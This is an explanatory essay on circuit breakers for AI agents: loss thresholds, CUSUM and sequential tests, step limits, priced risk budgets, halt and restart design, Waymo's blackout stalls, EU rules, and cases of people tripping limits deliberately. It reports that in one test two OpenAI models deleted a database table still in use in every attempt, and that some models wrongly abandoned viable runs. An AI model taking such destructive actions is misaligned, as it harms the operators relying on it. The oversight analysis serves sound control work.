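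Quality engineers often put a limit three standard deviations above the average, which here is $440. If daily losses follow a normal distribution, the symmetrical bell curve, a healthy agent will pass $440 about once in 740 days. But losses can't fall below zero, and they can occasionally be very large. A lognormal distribution has this lopsided shape. If losses are lognormal with the same average and standard deviation, a healthy agent will pass $440 about once in 80 days.

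The table shows the expected daily cost if losses are lognormal.

| Threshold | Days between false trips | Cost of false trips | Cost of faults | Total per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $440 | 80 | $37.70 | $4.40 | $42.10 |
| $600 | 860 | $3.50 | $6.00 | $9.50 |
| $700 | 3,500 | $0.90 | $7.00 | $7.90 |
| $800 | 13,300 | $0.20 | $8.00 | $8.20 |

The best threshold is near $700, more than six standard deviations above the average. Each extra dollar on the threshold adds one cent a day to the cost of faults but reduces the cost of false trips. At $440, that reduction is about 58 cents a day, so it is worth raising the threshold further. By about $710, it has shrunk to one cent, which only offsets the added cost of faults. The exact figure hardly matters, since any threshold between $650 and $800 costs at most 40 cents a day more than the best one.

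An error in the assumed loss distribution matters more. An operator who believed losses were normal would set the threshold at about $505 and expect to pay $5.30 a day. If losses were actually lognormal, the operator would pay about $19 a day.

Agents' spending seems lopsided. *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (2026) measured coding agents' token use and found a heavy right tail, with a few problems costing far more than the rest. On the same problem, the most expensive of four runs generally cost twice as much as the cheapest. *TokenCast* (2026) cites differences of up to 30 times between runs of one task. Neither paper studied refunds, but wrongly refunding one laptop can lose more money than a week of wrongly refunding socks.

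Rough estimates of the halt cost and the frequency of faults are enough, because the best threshold depends only on their ratio and changes slowly with it. If a halt cost $300 instead of $3,000, the best threshold would fall only to about $555. If faults were ten times rarer, it would rise to about $880.

A ratio of costs also determines when an agent should hand a single decision to a person. *Act or Escalate?* (2026) proves that expected cost is lowest when the agent acts only if its chance of being right is at least 1 − (cost of the person's time ÷ cost of an error). If a check costs $5 and a wrong refund costs $80, the agent should act only if it is at least 94% likely to be right. The proof assumes that the agent estimates this chance accurately, and the expected cost rises as the estimate becomes more biased in either direction.

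### When a breaker is worse than none

The table leaves out the $3,000 cost of the halt that follows a real fault. This adds $30 a day at every threshold, so it affects whether the company should have a breaker but not which threshold is best.

Suppose that with no breaker, a fault would lose $5,000 before an employee noticed it and corrected it without stopping the agent. Faults would then cost an average of $50 a day. A breaker set at $700 would reduce the total cost to about $38 a day, including the cost of halts after real faults. A breaker set at $440 would raise it to about $72 a day, so the company would do better with no breaker than with that one.

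*RESCUE* (2026), a paper on monitors that stop and reset robots, calculates a break-even rate of false alarms by dividing the expected saving from stopping failures early by the extra cost of a false alarm. For the refund agent at $440, the saving is $1,560 on 1% of days and a false alarm costs $3,000. The break-even rate is therefore one false alarm in about 190 days, but the breaker would trip falsely once in 80 days.

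### What the refund example leaves out

The calculation assumes that the company learns of each wrongful refund the same day. If it learns weeks later, or estimates the total from spot checks, the meter's errors will add to the day-to-day variation, and the threshold will have to be higher.

It also treats every day as independent and alike. Real losses cluster, for example in the returns season after Christmas, so false trips would too. A halt then would also cost more than one on a quiet night.

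Overshoot has little effect on which threshold is best. If the loss from every fault ran $500 past the threshold before the halt took effect, faults would cost another $5 a day whatever the threshold was.

A loss threshold's main weakness is that it can miss a fault that makes the agent only slightly worse. Suppose a change in the returns policy confuses the agent and raises all its losses by 40%, to an average of $280 a day. With a daily threshold of $700, the breaker would take about 200 days on average to trip, and by then the company would have lost an extra $16,000.

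### Adding up small excesses

A cumulative-sum test, or CUSUM, catches this kind of drift by carrying part of each day's loss forward. The Cambridge statistician E. S. Page published the method in 1954. The operator picks an allowance a little above the normal average, adds each day's excess over it to a running total, and subtracts any shortfall. The total never goes below zero, so a long run of good days can't build up credit that would hide a later problem:

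new total = the larger of 0 and (old total + today's loss − allowance)

The usual allowance is the normal average plus half the rise that the operator wants to catch. According to *Statistical Process Control* (Bourazas, 2026), this choice detects a rise of that size faster than any other test with the same average time between false alarms. For an $80 rise, the refund agent's allowance would be $240. A common limit for the total is five standard deviations, or $400 for this agent.

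| Day | Wrongful refunds | Excess over $240 | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $190 | −$50 | $0 |
| 2 | $290 | $50 | $50 |
| 3 | $230 | −$10 | $40 |
| 4 | $350 | $110 | $150 |
| 5 | $300 | $60 | $210 |
| 6 | $220 | −$20 | $190 |
| 7 | $330 | $90 | $280 |
| 8 | $290 | $50 | $330 |
| 9 | $340 | $100 | $430 |

The total passes $400 on the ninth day, although no single day came near even the $440 cap.

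*Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II*, a chapter of an online textbook on quality control, compares average detection times for independent, normally distributed observations. After a rise of one standard deviation, a three-standard-deviation cap takes 43.9 observations to react and a CUSUM takes 10.4. For the refund agent, those delays mean extra losses of about $3,500 with the cap and $830 with the CUSUM. The CUSUM also has fewer false alarms, one in 465 observations compared with one in 370 for the cap (counting unusually low readings as well as high ones).

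After a jump of three standard deviations, however, the cap reacts in 2.0 observations and the CUSUM in 2.6, so engineers often run both. The CUSUM is also better at detecting losses that rise gradually. In a small simulation in *GeomHerd* (2026), where the average rose steadily, the CUSUM took a median of 28 steps to raise the alarm, compared with 49 for a limit on single observations with the same false alarm rate.

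Skewed losses would set off both tests more often than the textbook figures suggest, so an operator should check the $400 limit against past records. A drift that costs $80 a day doesn't justify an automatic $3,000 halt, and a message asking an employee to look at the agent is probably enough.

Starting the CUSUM total at half the limit instead of zero makes it more sensitive just after a restart, when the repair may not have worked. The average time to detect a one-standard-deviation rise falls from 10.4 observations to 6.4, while the time between false alarms falls only from 465 to 430.

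### Checking the same run again and again

*Doomed from the Start* (2026), a paper on ending hopeless runs early, warns that the risk of stopping a good run accumulates over repeated checks. If a breaker checks a run after every step, and each check has an independent 1% chance of a false alarm, a good run with 20 checks has an 18% chance of being halted unnecessarily.

A sequential test controls the risk for the whole run. It keeps a running ratio of how likely the evidence would be in a failing run to how likely it would be in a healthy one. Suppose tool calls fail 10% of the time in healthy runs and 40% of the time in failing ones. The ratio starts at 1. Each failed call multiplies it by 4 (40% ÷ 10%), and each successful call multiplies it by two-thirds (60% ÷ 90%).

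If the breaker trips when the ratio reaches 20, a healthy run has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever tripping it, however many steps it takes. Three failures at the start of a run bring the ratio to 64 and halt the run, but if three successes come first, the same three failures bring it only to 19 and the run continues.

The guarantee depends on knowing the true failure rates. *E-valuator* (Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues, 2025) estimates the ratio from recorded runs instead. Another model scores each step, and the software learns how the scores differ between successful and failed runs. It then finds the highest ratio each successful run reached and sets the threshold above nearly all of them. On one dataset, stopping runs this way kept up to 90% of the agent's accuracy while using 80% of the tokens.

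Early stopping saves money only if the work it avoids costs more than the monitoring and the good runs it ends by mistake. *StopLoss* (2026) also sets its threshold from successful runs. In one test on coding tasks, it kept 99.0% of the runs that would have succeeded and cut the cost per solved task by 4.5%. Having a general-purpose model judge the agent's progress raised the cost. On a more expensive set of tasks, the saving from *StopLoss* reached 31%.

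Agents that judge their own chances of success face the same tradeoff. Of the models that Lin and colleagues tested, GPT-5.2 saved the most tokens by stopping early, but it also wrongly abandoned the most runs (6.6%). The more cautious Claude Opus wrongly abandoned 2.2%.

### How long should the window be?

Good and bad days partly cancel over a longer window, so a weekly cap can allow less loss per day than a daily cap. If days are independent, the refund agent's weekly losses average $1,400 with a standard deviation of about $212. A weekly cap three standard deviations above the average would be $2,035, or $291 a day, compared with the daily cap of $440. Weekly totals are also less skewed than daily ones, so the normal distribution gives a better estimate of how often the cap will trip falsely.

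But a sudden fault on Monday morning could cost more than $1,800 before the weekly cap stopped it. An operator can use a short window with a loose threshold for sudden faults and a long window with a tight one for slow drifts, as Google does with burn rates. Each extra limit adds false trips, so the operator should count the false trips from all limits together.

If the loss window restarts at a fixed time, a fault that spans the restart can lose almost twice the threshold without tripping the breaker. With a $700 daily threshold that resets at midnight, for example, a fault that begins in the evening could lose $699 before midnight and another $699 after it. A trailing window, which always covers the last 24 hours, would stop the fault at $700.

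### How many steps are safe?

Some events, such as an agent getting into another company's systems, are so serious that the operator wants to avoid even one. Adding up losses doesn't help prevent them, but limiting the length of a run does, because each further step is another chance for such an event to happen.

Bouke (2026), in *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents*, gives a formula for the longest run that keeps the risk within a chosen tolerance. At each step the agent may finish the task, stop safely, or have an effect outside its permitted scope. Otherwise it continues. The hazard of an ending is the chance that it happens at a given step if the run has lasted that long. If *e* is the hazard of the bad event, *h* the total hazard of all the endings and *ε* the tolerance, the largest number of steps is:

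K = ln(1 − εh/e) ÷ ln(1 − h), rounded down

If a bad event has a hazard (e) of 0.001 per step, the total hazard (h) is 0.05 and the tolerance (ε) is 1%, then εh/e is 0.5. Since ln(0.5) ÷ ln(0.95) is 13.5, the agent may take at most 13 steps.

The formula ignores the downside of halting runs, which is large in this example. The breaker would halt the 51% of runs still going after 13 steps, and this would lower the risk of the bad event from 2% to 1%. The risk is only 2% with no limit because the other runs would finish or stop first.

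Making the agent more likely to stop on its own could work better. If the total hazard were 0.10 and the hazard of the bad event stayed at 0.001, at most 1% of runs would end badly, however long they ran, so the operator would not need a step limit.

A risk that is tolerable for one run can also be too high for an operator with many runs. At 13 steps, the bad event has a 0.97% chance of happening in a single run, but about a 62% chance of happening at least once in 100 independent runs.

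The formula assumes that the hazards stay constant throughout a run. An agent may behave differently as it runs out of permitted approaches, or if it knows how many steps remain, so hazards measured with a 50-step limit may not hold with a 13-step limit. Good estimates are also hard to find. Bouke examined 102 published evaluations of agent safety. None reported everything needed to estimate the hazards, and 79 did not separate runs that used up their budget from runs that failed. Operators would have to record for themselves how each run ended and at which step.

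### Charging each action against the budget

The refund agent's breaker counts losses after they happen. *Insuring Every Action* (Chen, 2026) proposes charging for risk beforehand, much as an insurer sets money aside for each policy it sells. Before a risky action, software makes a cautious estimate of how much more the action could lose than a safe alternative, such as drafting the refund for a person to approve. This estimate is the charge. If the remaining budget covers it, the software deducts it and carries out the action. If not, the software takes the safe alternative. The agent doesn't get the charge back when an action goes well.

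Chen, a researcher in risk and insurance, tested this in a simulation with five customer-service requests, including a routine return, a refund flagged as possible fraud and an account deletion. Refusing legitimate requests carried a penalty, so blocking everything also produced losses. The table shows how much of the agent's authority each control released, which is the share of proposed actions it allowed, with riskier and larger actions counting for more.

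| Control | Authority released | Average loss |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | $302 |
| Fixed cap on each action | 75% | $287 |
| Priced budget of 100 | 20% | $13 |
| Priced budget of 200 | 40% | $42 |
| Priced budget of 400 | 63% | $52 |
| Priced budget of 700 | 77% | $147 |
| Priced budget of 1,000 | 100% | $302 |

The fixed cap held back a quarter of the agent's authority but prevented only 5% of the loss. A priced budget of 700 released slightly more authority with about half the loss. A budget of about 400 seems a better setting, because raising it from 200 to 400 releases 23 percentage points more authority for $10 of extra loss, while raising it from 400 to 700 releases 14 points more for $95.

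Five invented scenarios can't show how large the benefit would be in a real company. The fixed cap also applied to each action separately, so the experiment doesn't show that a cap on daily losses would do as badly.

The charges also need to be set carefully. One version of the software charged nothing for payments up to $50, so ten $50 coupons used none of the budget, while a single $500 refund incurred a charge of 675. Chen fixed this by adding up the payments to each customer and charging for the total.

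In a separate test on databases, raising the budget by 4%, as an operator might do to avoid a few halts, roughly quadrupled the average loss. With a budget of 6,250, no agent could delete a table, and the average loss was $227. A budget of 6,500 covered the charge for a deletion, 53% of runs included one, and the average loss was $947.

A budget that works for one job may be useless for another. Releasing half of the agent's authority took a budget of 289 in the refund simulation and 6,457 in the database test. The choice of model matters too. In live trials with a budget of 6,500, two OpenAI models deleted a table that was still in use in all five of their attempts, while DeepSeek-V3.1 did so in two of five.

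### Multiples of normal spending

Many operators use a simpler rule and set the threshold at a multiple of normal spending. Chedal's *The Cost Circuit Breaker* describes a company that runs nine agents for $15 to $20 a day. It warns staff at $50 and has what it calls a halt at $100, about 2.5 and 5 times normal spending. Busy but legitimate days reach $30 to $40, so a $30 warning would have gone off constantly.

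The $100 limit sends an alert and a person decides which agents to pause, so it isn't really a breaker. Chedal argues that stopping all nine agents automatically would leave articles half published and data half saved, though automatic halts make sense for agents that can change financial records or live systems. The company's limits also miss slow growth in spending. A drift from $15 to $25 a day never reaches the $50 warning, so a weekly report has to catch it.

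For the refund agent, five times the average is $1,000. If losses are lognormal, that threshold would cost about $10 a day, which is about $2 more than the best threshold and $32 less than one set at three standard deviations. A warning at 2.5 times the average, or $500, would go off needlessly about twice a year.

The multiples work less well when an agent's losses vary less. If the standard deviation were $20 instead of $80, the best threshold would be about $300, and a halt at $1,000 would let each fault cause more than three times the necessary loss. A multiple of the average also goes out of date when the provider changes its prices. If prices doubled, the company's normal day would cost $30 to $40. In that case, Chedal recommends measuring a new baseline for a week before adjusting the limits.

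In the refund example, when records are thin, it is better to set the threshold somewhat too high than too low. A threshold of $440 costs $34 a day more than one of $700, while a threshold of $1,000 costs only $2 a day more. This is because halts are expensive and faults are rare. For an agent that is cheap to halt and often goes wrong, it may be safer to set the threshold too low.

### Trial periods

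An operator can test a threshold by having the breaker record when it would have tripped, without halting the agent. laravelsecurityaudit's *laravel-ai-circuit-breaker*, an open-source package for web applications, works this way by default. It counts calls and estimated tokens for each user and logs any breach of its limits, but blocks nothing until the operator switches enforcement on. Its default limits include 25 calls and five repeats of the same call, and a trial can show whether these are too tight for a particular agent.

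Someone has to investigate each recorded trip to find out whether anything was wrong. If the refund agent passed $440 three times in a trial, each time because the day was busy, the threshold is too low. If one of the trips was caused by a real fault, the investigator can also see from the records how much money a halt would have saved.

Two weeks, the baseline period that Chedal recommends, is long enough to find a normal day's spending but too short to measure rare false trips. A breaker that tripped falsely on one day in ten would still have a 23% chance of getting through 14 days without a trip. Sadhuka and colleagues give a formula for the smallest number of good runs that can support a guarantee:

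n = ln(δ) ÷ ln(1 − α), rounded up

α is the highest acceptable rate of false alarms, and δ is the accepted chance that the guarantee is wrong. With δ at 5%, guaranteeing a false alarm rate of at most 5% takes 59 good runs, 1% takes 299 and 0.1% takes 2,995. If each run is a day of refunds, 2,995 runs is more than eight years of records, so an operator with a daily threshold has to assume some shape for the distribution, as the refund example did. A threshold for single tasks is much easier to check, since an agent that completes 200 tasks a day would supply 2,995 in about two weeks.

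The operator can replay the same records with many different thresholds. *GainCtrl* (2026), a system that decides when an agent should give up on an attempt, does this by simulating early stopping on complete recorded runs. It discards every threshold that lowers the quality of results by more than a set allowance, then picks the cheapest of the rest.

Testing a threshold by replaying past runs requires runs that nobody stopped. Once the operator turns enforcement on, the records end at each halt, so the operator can't tell from them whether the agent would have recovered. The operator can still learn whether the threshold is too low by having a person review each halted run and let it finish under supervision if it looks harmless. During the trial, when enforcement is off, the limit under test doesn't halt the agent, so the operator needs a second, higher limit that does.

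## What should a halt stop, and how should work resume?

The cost of a halt depends on what the agent is doing when it stops, so the single $3,000 figure used for the refund agent was a simplification. Suppose an agent moves $500 between two accounts by withdrawing it from one and then depositing it in the other. If a breaker stops the agent after the withdrawal, the $500 never reaches the second account. An agent replacing a faulty server may have switched off the old one without starting the new one. A driverless car that stops on the spot may be in the middle of a junction.

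### From refusing new work to stopping everything

Under the mildest halt, the agent finishes the jobs it has started but takes on no new ones, so it leaves nothing half done. This doesn't help if the fault lies in a job already under way. The accounting agent ran up its bill on a single corrupted record, so withholding other records would have saved nothing.

A read-only halt stops the agent from changing anything but lets it look things up. A customer-service agent could keep telling people where their parcels are while an employee handles the refunds. But a read-only halt wouldn't stop an agent stuck in a loop of paid queries, which can lose money without changing any records. Switching to read-only at the wrong moment would also strand the $500.

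A stricter halt ends the current job safely and then stops the agent. For the transfer, that means either paying the $500 into the second account or returning it to the first. Databases can group several changes into one transaction, which takes effect completely or not at all. If the accounts are at different banks, the operator has to prepare a reversing step beforehand.

Separate software should do this clean-up, because the agent's reasoning may be faulty. The clean-up also needs a deadline and some money held back from the budget, just as *Bounded Loops* reserves some for a handoff note.

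The most severe halt stops everything at once by cancelling calls in progress and withdrawing the agent's credentials. It makes sense when an attacker may control the agent or when the next step could do serious harm. After the halt, people have to find and repair whatever the agent left unfinished.

### Waymo's cars in the San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a power cut affected nearly a third of San Francisco and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in the city, had designed its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop. A car could also send a remote worker a request to confirm it was safe to go, and it waited for an answer. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the company had introduced these checks out of caution in its early days and found that they worked in smaller power cuts.

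In a filing to California's regulator, Waymo (2026) reported that requests from its cars rose far above their usual level at about 5 p.m., leaving some stopped at dark junctions waiting for a reply. At about 5:55 p.m. it suspended rides and stepped up its efforts to park the cars or call them back to depots. It resumed service the next day, except where the power was still out.

Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars drove in the affected area and made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. Waymo cautions that this total includes stops caused by congestion and other drivers. The county transport authority, SFCTA, writes of over 1,500 stalled robotaxis, but Waymo counted stops, and a car could stop more than once. After more than 96% of the stops, the car drove on by itself. People had to retrieve the car in at least 63 cases. Waymo's cars also crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day.

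Each of these cars failed closed while it waited for a person, without any loss threshold being involved. That is reasonable for one car and a short wait, but the shared queue caused problems. Suppose 20 remote workers each answer two requests a minute, or 40 in total. At 35 requests a minute, few cars wait long. At 60, the queue grows by 20 cars a minute, so after ten minutes it holds 200 cars and a new request takes five minutes to reach a worker.

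Much of the disruption fell on other people. *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) lists 42 reported incidents involving driverless cars between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. A stationary Waymo car delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes, and one public transport vehicle lost 41 minutes. Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline 31 times, for a total of more than two and a half hours, and spent most of that time on hold. The city concedes that its records can't fully separate the effects of the cars from those of the power cut.

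Reports peaked between 6 and 8 p.m., after Waymo had suspended rides. The suspension didn't help cars that were already stuck. The backlog doesn't explain every incident. Firefighters arriving at the burning substation at 2:20 p.m., hours before requests surged, had to move a Waymo car that was blocking traffic.

Waymo has since added an alert for sudden increases in requests about dark signals. It can also mark a whole region as blacked out, so that cars there send fewer requests for help. Both changes let Waymo treat a power cut as one event instead of hundreds of separate requests. An operator of software agents could similarly group halts that have a common cause. If a supplier's database fails and 200 agents stop, one person could then make a single decision for all of them.

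City supervisors doubted that Waymo's promised changes were enough, according to KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026). In Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025), Philip Koopman, an autonomous vehicle expert at Carnegie Mellon University, argued that regulators should demand proof that the cars could cope with an earthquake. San Francisco wants companies to agree on emergency plans with the city and rehearse them, with stricter requirements for larger fleets.

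### Slowing a group of agents before stopping it

*Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) proposes a staged halt for markets in which agents trade and delegate work to each other. Software would watch for warning signs, such as a rapid rise in transactions between agents, one group taking an unusual share of the resources, or a jump in the number of new tools. It would first raise transaction costs or limit the request rate for particular agents or parts of the market. In the most serious cases, it would pause all non-essential agents. The paper reports no test of this proposal.

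Raising prices slows only agents that respond to them. The accounting agent kept calling a failing tool at $3.30 a time, so doubling the price would have raised its losses to more than $1,600 a minute. At the higher price, a spending limit would have stopped it in half the time, but after the same loss. A rate limit would have slowed it whether or not it responded to prices.

To pause every non-essential agent, the operator needs to list the essential ones before the emergency. This is difficult because essential agents may depend on others that seem dispensable.

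A halt must also stop work that an agent has delegated to others. Tomašev and colleagues therefore call for reliable tracking of every delegated task. Without it, an operator could stop the agent that ordered a search while its ten helpers kept paying for results that nobody would use.

Under the proposal, the market would return to full operation once the anomaly had been classified and, if necessary, contained. This guards against a hasty restart, but a false trip may have no identifiable cause. Unless someone had the authority to classify it as a false alarm, the pause could go on indefinitely.

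### Restarting into the same fault

An automatic cooldown restarts the agent after a set time, which can be expensive if the fault remains. Suppose the refund agent loses $70 a minute because of a misread policy, and nobody corrects the error for 24 hours. The breaker trips at $700, and its count returns to zero at each restart.

| Restart rule | Trips in 24 hours | Total loss |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic, after one hour | 21 | $14,700 |
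| Automatic, with the wait doubling after each trip | 5 | $3,500 |
| Trial with a $50 limit, one hour after each trip | 24 | $1,850 |
| Only after a person has fixed the fault | 1 | $700 |

The $50 trial is a half-open state with a smaller budget. It limits the loss well here because the fault appears immediately. If the fault affected only one request in 20, a trial of three requests would miss it 86% of the time.

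Human review loses the least money to wrongful refunds, but the agent stays off until a reviewer is free. If 200 agents trip together and two reviewers spend ten minutes on each, the last agent restarts almost 17 hours later. Reviewers under that pressure may approve restarts without checking them, which is no safer than a cooldown.

Whoever approves the restart has to check that something has changed. A pause alone may not help. On 7 January 2016, China's share index reached its second limit about a minute after trading resumed. If the accounting agent had restarted with the corrupted record still first in its list, it would probably have entered the same loop. The operator could set that record aside for a person and let the agent continue with the next record.

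If an agent restarts with its full history, it rereads any text that misled it. Clearing the history avoids this, but the agent may then not know which payments it has already made and could repeat them. Keeping a list of completed actions outside the agent lets the operator clear the history without risking duplicate payments.

Even a healthy agent may trip the breaker again when it resumes work with a backlog. The refund agent's wrongful refunds average $200 a day. If it returns after two days and clears three days of requests at once, the expected total is $600, and it has roughly a one in five chance of passing its $700 threshold. The operator can avoid this by releasing the backlog gradually or raising the threshold in proportion to the extra work.

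### What a reopening auction adds

Stock exchanges often reopen after a halt with an auction. Traders submit orders during the pause, but nobody trades until the exchange has found the price at which the most shares can change hands. Suppose buyers want 1,000 shares at $50, 3,000 at $48 and 5,000 at $46, while sellers offer 4,000, 3,000 and 1,500 at those prices, respectively. The exchange would reopen at $48, because 3,000 shares can trade at that price, compared with 1,000 at $50 and 1,500 at $46.

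If normal trading resumed right after a cooldown, the first few orders would set the price. The auction gathers information from everyone before any trade takes effect, and an exchange can extend it if the orders are badly out of balance.

An operator could borrow this idea by having a halted agent propose its next 50 refunds without paying them. An employee would compare the batch with the company's policy and then release it or keep the agent stopped. This is safer than a half-open trial, in which the test refunds are actually paid. But an auction draws on many independent traders, while the 50 proposals all come from one agent and may share the same mistake. The batch is useful only if the employee checks it against something other than the agent's own reasoning.

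### What EU law requires

The EU's AI Act requires that people overseeing a high-risk system, such as software for screening job applicants, can interrupt it with a "stop" button or similar procedure. An automatic breaker with no manual control would probably not satisfy this requirement, because it concerns what people can do. Once interrupted, the system must come to a halt "in a safe state". The European Commission's *Article 14*, the current text of the provision on human oversight, doesn't define that state and has no rule on restarting.

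These duties don't apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) sets their start date as 2 December 2027 for high-risk uses listed in the Act, such as recruitment, and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices. Systems already in use by then are generally exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. An ordinary refund agent would probably not count as high-risk.

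Firms that trade by algorithm already face more detailed rules. The European Commission's 2016 standards require a "kill functionality" that can immediately cancel any or all of a firm's unexecuted orders. This requirement has applied since 3 January 2018, according to Better Regulation's *Article 12 Kill functionality*. The firm must also know which algorithm, trader or client is responsible for each order, so that it can cancel some orders without cancelling all of them.

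ESMA, the EU's markets regulator, explains in *Kill functionality* (2017) that a firm must be able to withdraw all orders, or any subset, with a single decision. It doesn't require one button connected to every system, and it suggests gradual procedures to limit disorder in the market.

Cancelling orders doesn't undo completed trades, so a firm that has already bought shares still owns them and can lose money on them. The standards therefore require a plan for managing outstanding positions. The firm must also be able to shut down an algorithm without causing disorderly trading, and it must review and test these arrangements every year.

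They also include a restart rule that would suit many agents. After a set number of repeated executions, the firm's software must disable the trading system until a designated staff member re-enables it.

The European Union's 2016 rules for trading venues require arrangements for resuming trading within about two hours of a disruptive incident, with almost no loss of data. ESMA has since sent the European Commission revised draft rules on venues' circuit breakers, according to Markets Media.

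### What a halt costs, and who could gain

The $3,000 cost of halting the refund agent might consist of $600 to investigate the trip, $400 to repair unfinished refunds, $500 to pay employees to process requests by hand, and $1,500 in lost profit from missed sales. A long or repeated halt could also drive customers away for good.

Only part of this cost can benefit a competitor. The $1,500 in staff costs weakens the company slightly but earns its competitors nothing. If a third of the lost sales go to one rival with similar margins, that rival gains about $500. A read-only halt that kept half of those sales would cut the gain to about $250, so a milder halt can also make a deliberate trip less rewarding.

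Costs to outsiders don't appear in this sum. Waymo lost an evening's fares, while a patient waited 40 minutes longer for an ambulance.

The timing of a halt can matter more than its average cost. Ten minutes offline at midday may cost a bidding agent's owner nothing, but a halt during the last ten minutes of an auction for a contract worth $50,000 in profit could let the next-highest bidder win the contract.

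## Who has tripped automatic limits on purpose, and what did they gain?

Bidders in online auctions were blocking each other's accounts by entering wrong passwords, according to a report from Yahoo cited in *Securing Passwords Against Dictionary Attacks* (Pinkas and Sander, 2002). Some websites lock an account for a while after several wrong passwords to slow down thieves who are guessing, but anyone who knows a rival's username can trigger the lock.

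Suppose a camera is worth $300 to one bidder and $250 to another, and the first bidder leads at $180 with a minute to go. Normally the price would rise to about $250 and the first bidder would win. If the second bidder enters a few wrong passwords to lock the first one out, then bids $185, they get the camera for $65 less than it is worth to them. The seller receives about $65 less, and the first bidder misses out on a $50 gain.

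People usually tell this story about eBay rather than Yahoo. In *CWE-645*, an entry in its public catalogue of software weaknesses, MITRE calls it "the eBay attack" and says that eBay locked out the highest bidder after three failed logins. But Pinkas and Sander, citing a news article from the time, say that eBay had chosen not to lock accounts because of such risks. Yahoo is the better-supported example because MITRE's entry dates only from 2008.

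Lockouts were also expensive for the websites, because locked-out customers phoned for help. Pinkas and Sander put the cost of a call at more than $25, so a customer locked out once every five years would cost at least $5 a year. And lockouts did little to stop a thief who tried one common password on each of thousands of accounts, because no account had enough failed attempts to trigger a lockout.

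Pinkas and Sander proposed replacing the account lock with a test that people can pass and programs can't, such as reading distorted letters. The owner can then still log in while someone else is entering wrong passwords. MITRE also suggests counting failures by internet address as well as by username, so the system can block the person guessing instead of the owner.

### Clicks that use up a rival's budget

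Search advertising has a limit much like an agent's spending cap. A company pays the search engine for each click on its advert, and the advert disappears once the company's daily budget runs out. *Click Fraud* (Wilbur and Zhu, 2009) studies fake clicks, which people make either to earn money for websites that carry the adverts or to exhaust an advertiser's budget.

Wilbur and Zhu find that the way search engines sell advertising space gives companies a motive to fake clicks on a competitor's ads. Companies bid for the top position, and when the highest bidder's budget runs out, the next company moves up without paying a higher price per click. This is a better motive than making the competitor pay more, which is weak on its own because fake clicks also cost the attacker something.

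The more an advertiser pays per click, the fewer clicks it takes to use up the budget and remove the advert. Wilbur and Zhu cite an average price of $35 per click for the phrase "mesothelioma attorney", which people search for when they want a lawyer for an asbestos-related cancer. At that price, 20 clicks use up a $700 budget, compared with 1,400 clicks at 50 cents each.

KrebsOnSecurity (2014), a news site about computer crime, described a seller called GoodGoogle who offered this as a service on Russian-language forums. GoodGoogle charged $100 to block between three and ten adverts for 24 hours. For a flat fee of $1,000, a small business could keep a handful of competitors' adverts offline indefinitely, with a three-week warranty. GoodGoogle refused to explain how the service worked and pointed instead to satisfied customers on the forums, so the prices are some evidence of demand but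 weaker evidence that the service worked.

A reader who commented on the article described being the target of a similar attack. Clicks from about 20 internet addresses in Venezuela had used up the daily limit on the adverts of the reader's company, which lost two days of advertising. The company then blocked the whole country, and the clicks stopped. The reader didn't say who was responsible.

Search engines normally refund advertisers who can show that clicks were fake, and Google paid $90 million in 2006 to settle a lawsuit over such clicks. But a refund doesn't bring back the customers who went to the rival behind the attack while the advert was down, so it doesn't reduce the rival's reward.

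### Would a bigger budget help?

Wilbur and Zhu's model shows how the size of the budget affects a rival's motive. Suppose customers click on an advert *n* times a day and a rival adds *z* fake clicks, all spread evenly through the day. The budget covers *K* clicks. If the total exceeds *K*, the advert disappears early and the advertiser loses this many customer clicks:

customer clicks lost = n × (1 − K ÷ (n + z))

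The table shows the result for an advertiser with 40 customer clicks a day.

| Fake clicks | Customer clicks lost if the budget covers 40 | Customer clicks lost if the budget covers 80 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8 | 0 |
| 20 | 13 | 0 |
| 40 | 20 | 0 |
| 80 | 27 | 13 |

With the smaller budget, the rival's first ten fake clicks have the greatest effect. Going from 40 fake clicks to 80 removes only seven more customers. Wilbur and Zhu also assume that each extra click is riskier than the last, because a larger number is easier to trace.

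If the advertiser has the larger budget, the rival gets nothing from the first 40 clicks. In the model's solution, an advertiser who can predict how many clicks will arrive sets a budget large enough to cover them all. A rival who expects this makes no fake clicks, since they would cost money and achieve nothing, so the advertiser never has to spend the extra budget.

This solution stops working when the advertiser can't predict the number of clicks. Websites that earn money from adverts may also be faking clicks, in numbers that vary. A tight budget protects the advertiser on days with unusually many fake clicks, but it also makes it easy for a rival to use up the budget so that the advert stops showing. Wilbur and Zhu find that the best response to either threat leaves the advertiser open to harm from the other. The operator of an agent faces the same dilemma when choosing a threshold.

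The search engine that enforces the limit may not want to stop every attack, because it is paid for each fake click it fails to detect. In Wilbur and Zhu's model, fake clicks reduce a search engine's revenue when advertisers compete closely, because the advertisers respond by cutting their budgets. But its revenue can rise when one advertiser values the top position far more than the others and keeps paying regardless. Wilbur and Zhu suggest that a neutral outsider should audit the detection systems.

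### A threat to get a website suspended

Websites that carry Google's adverts earn money when visitors click on them, so some owners fake clicks. Google suspends sites with too much suspicious traffic. In February 2020, KrebsOnSecurity (2020) published an extortion email sent to an honest site owner. The sender demanded $5,000 in bitcoin and threatened otherwise to flood the site with automated clicks until Google suspended its adverts. The sender predicted a suspension of about a month, followed by a second attack that could make the ban permanent.

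An extortionist gains nothing from the suspension itself and only needs the owner to fear it. If the site earns $20,000 a month, a month's suspension would cost the owner $20,000. An owner who thought the attack more than 25% likely, and believed that paying would prevent it, would expect to save money by paying the $5,000. (The sender could of course come back and ask for more.)

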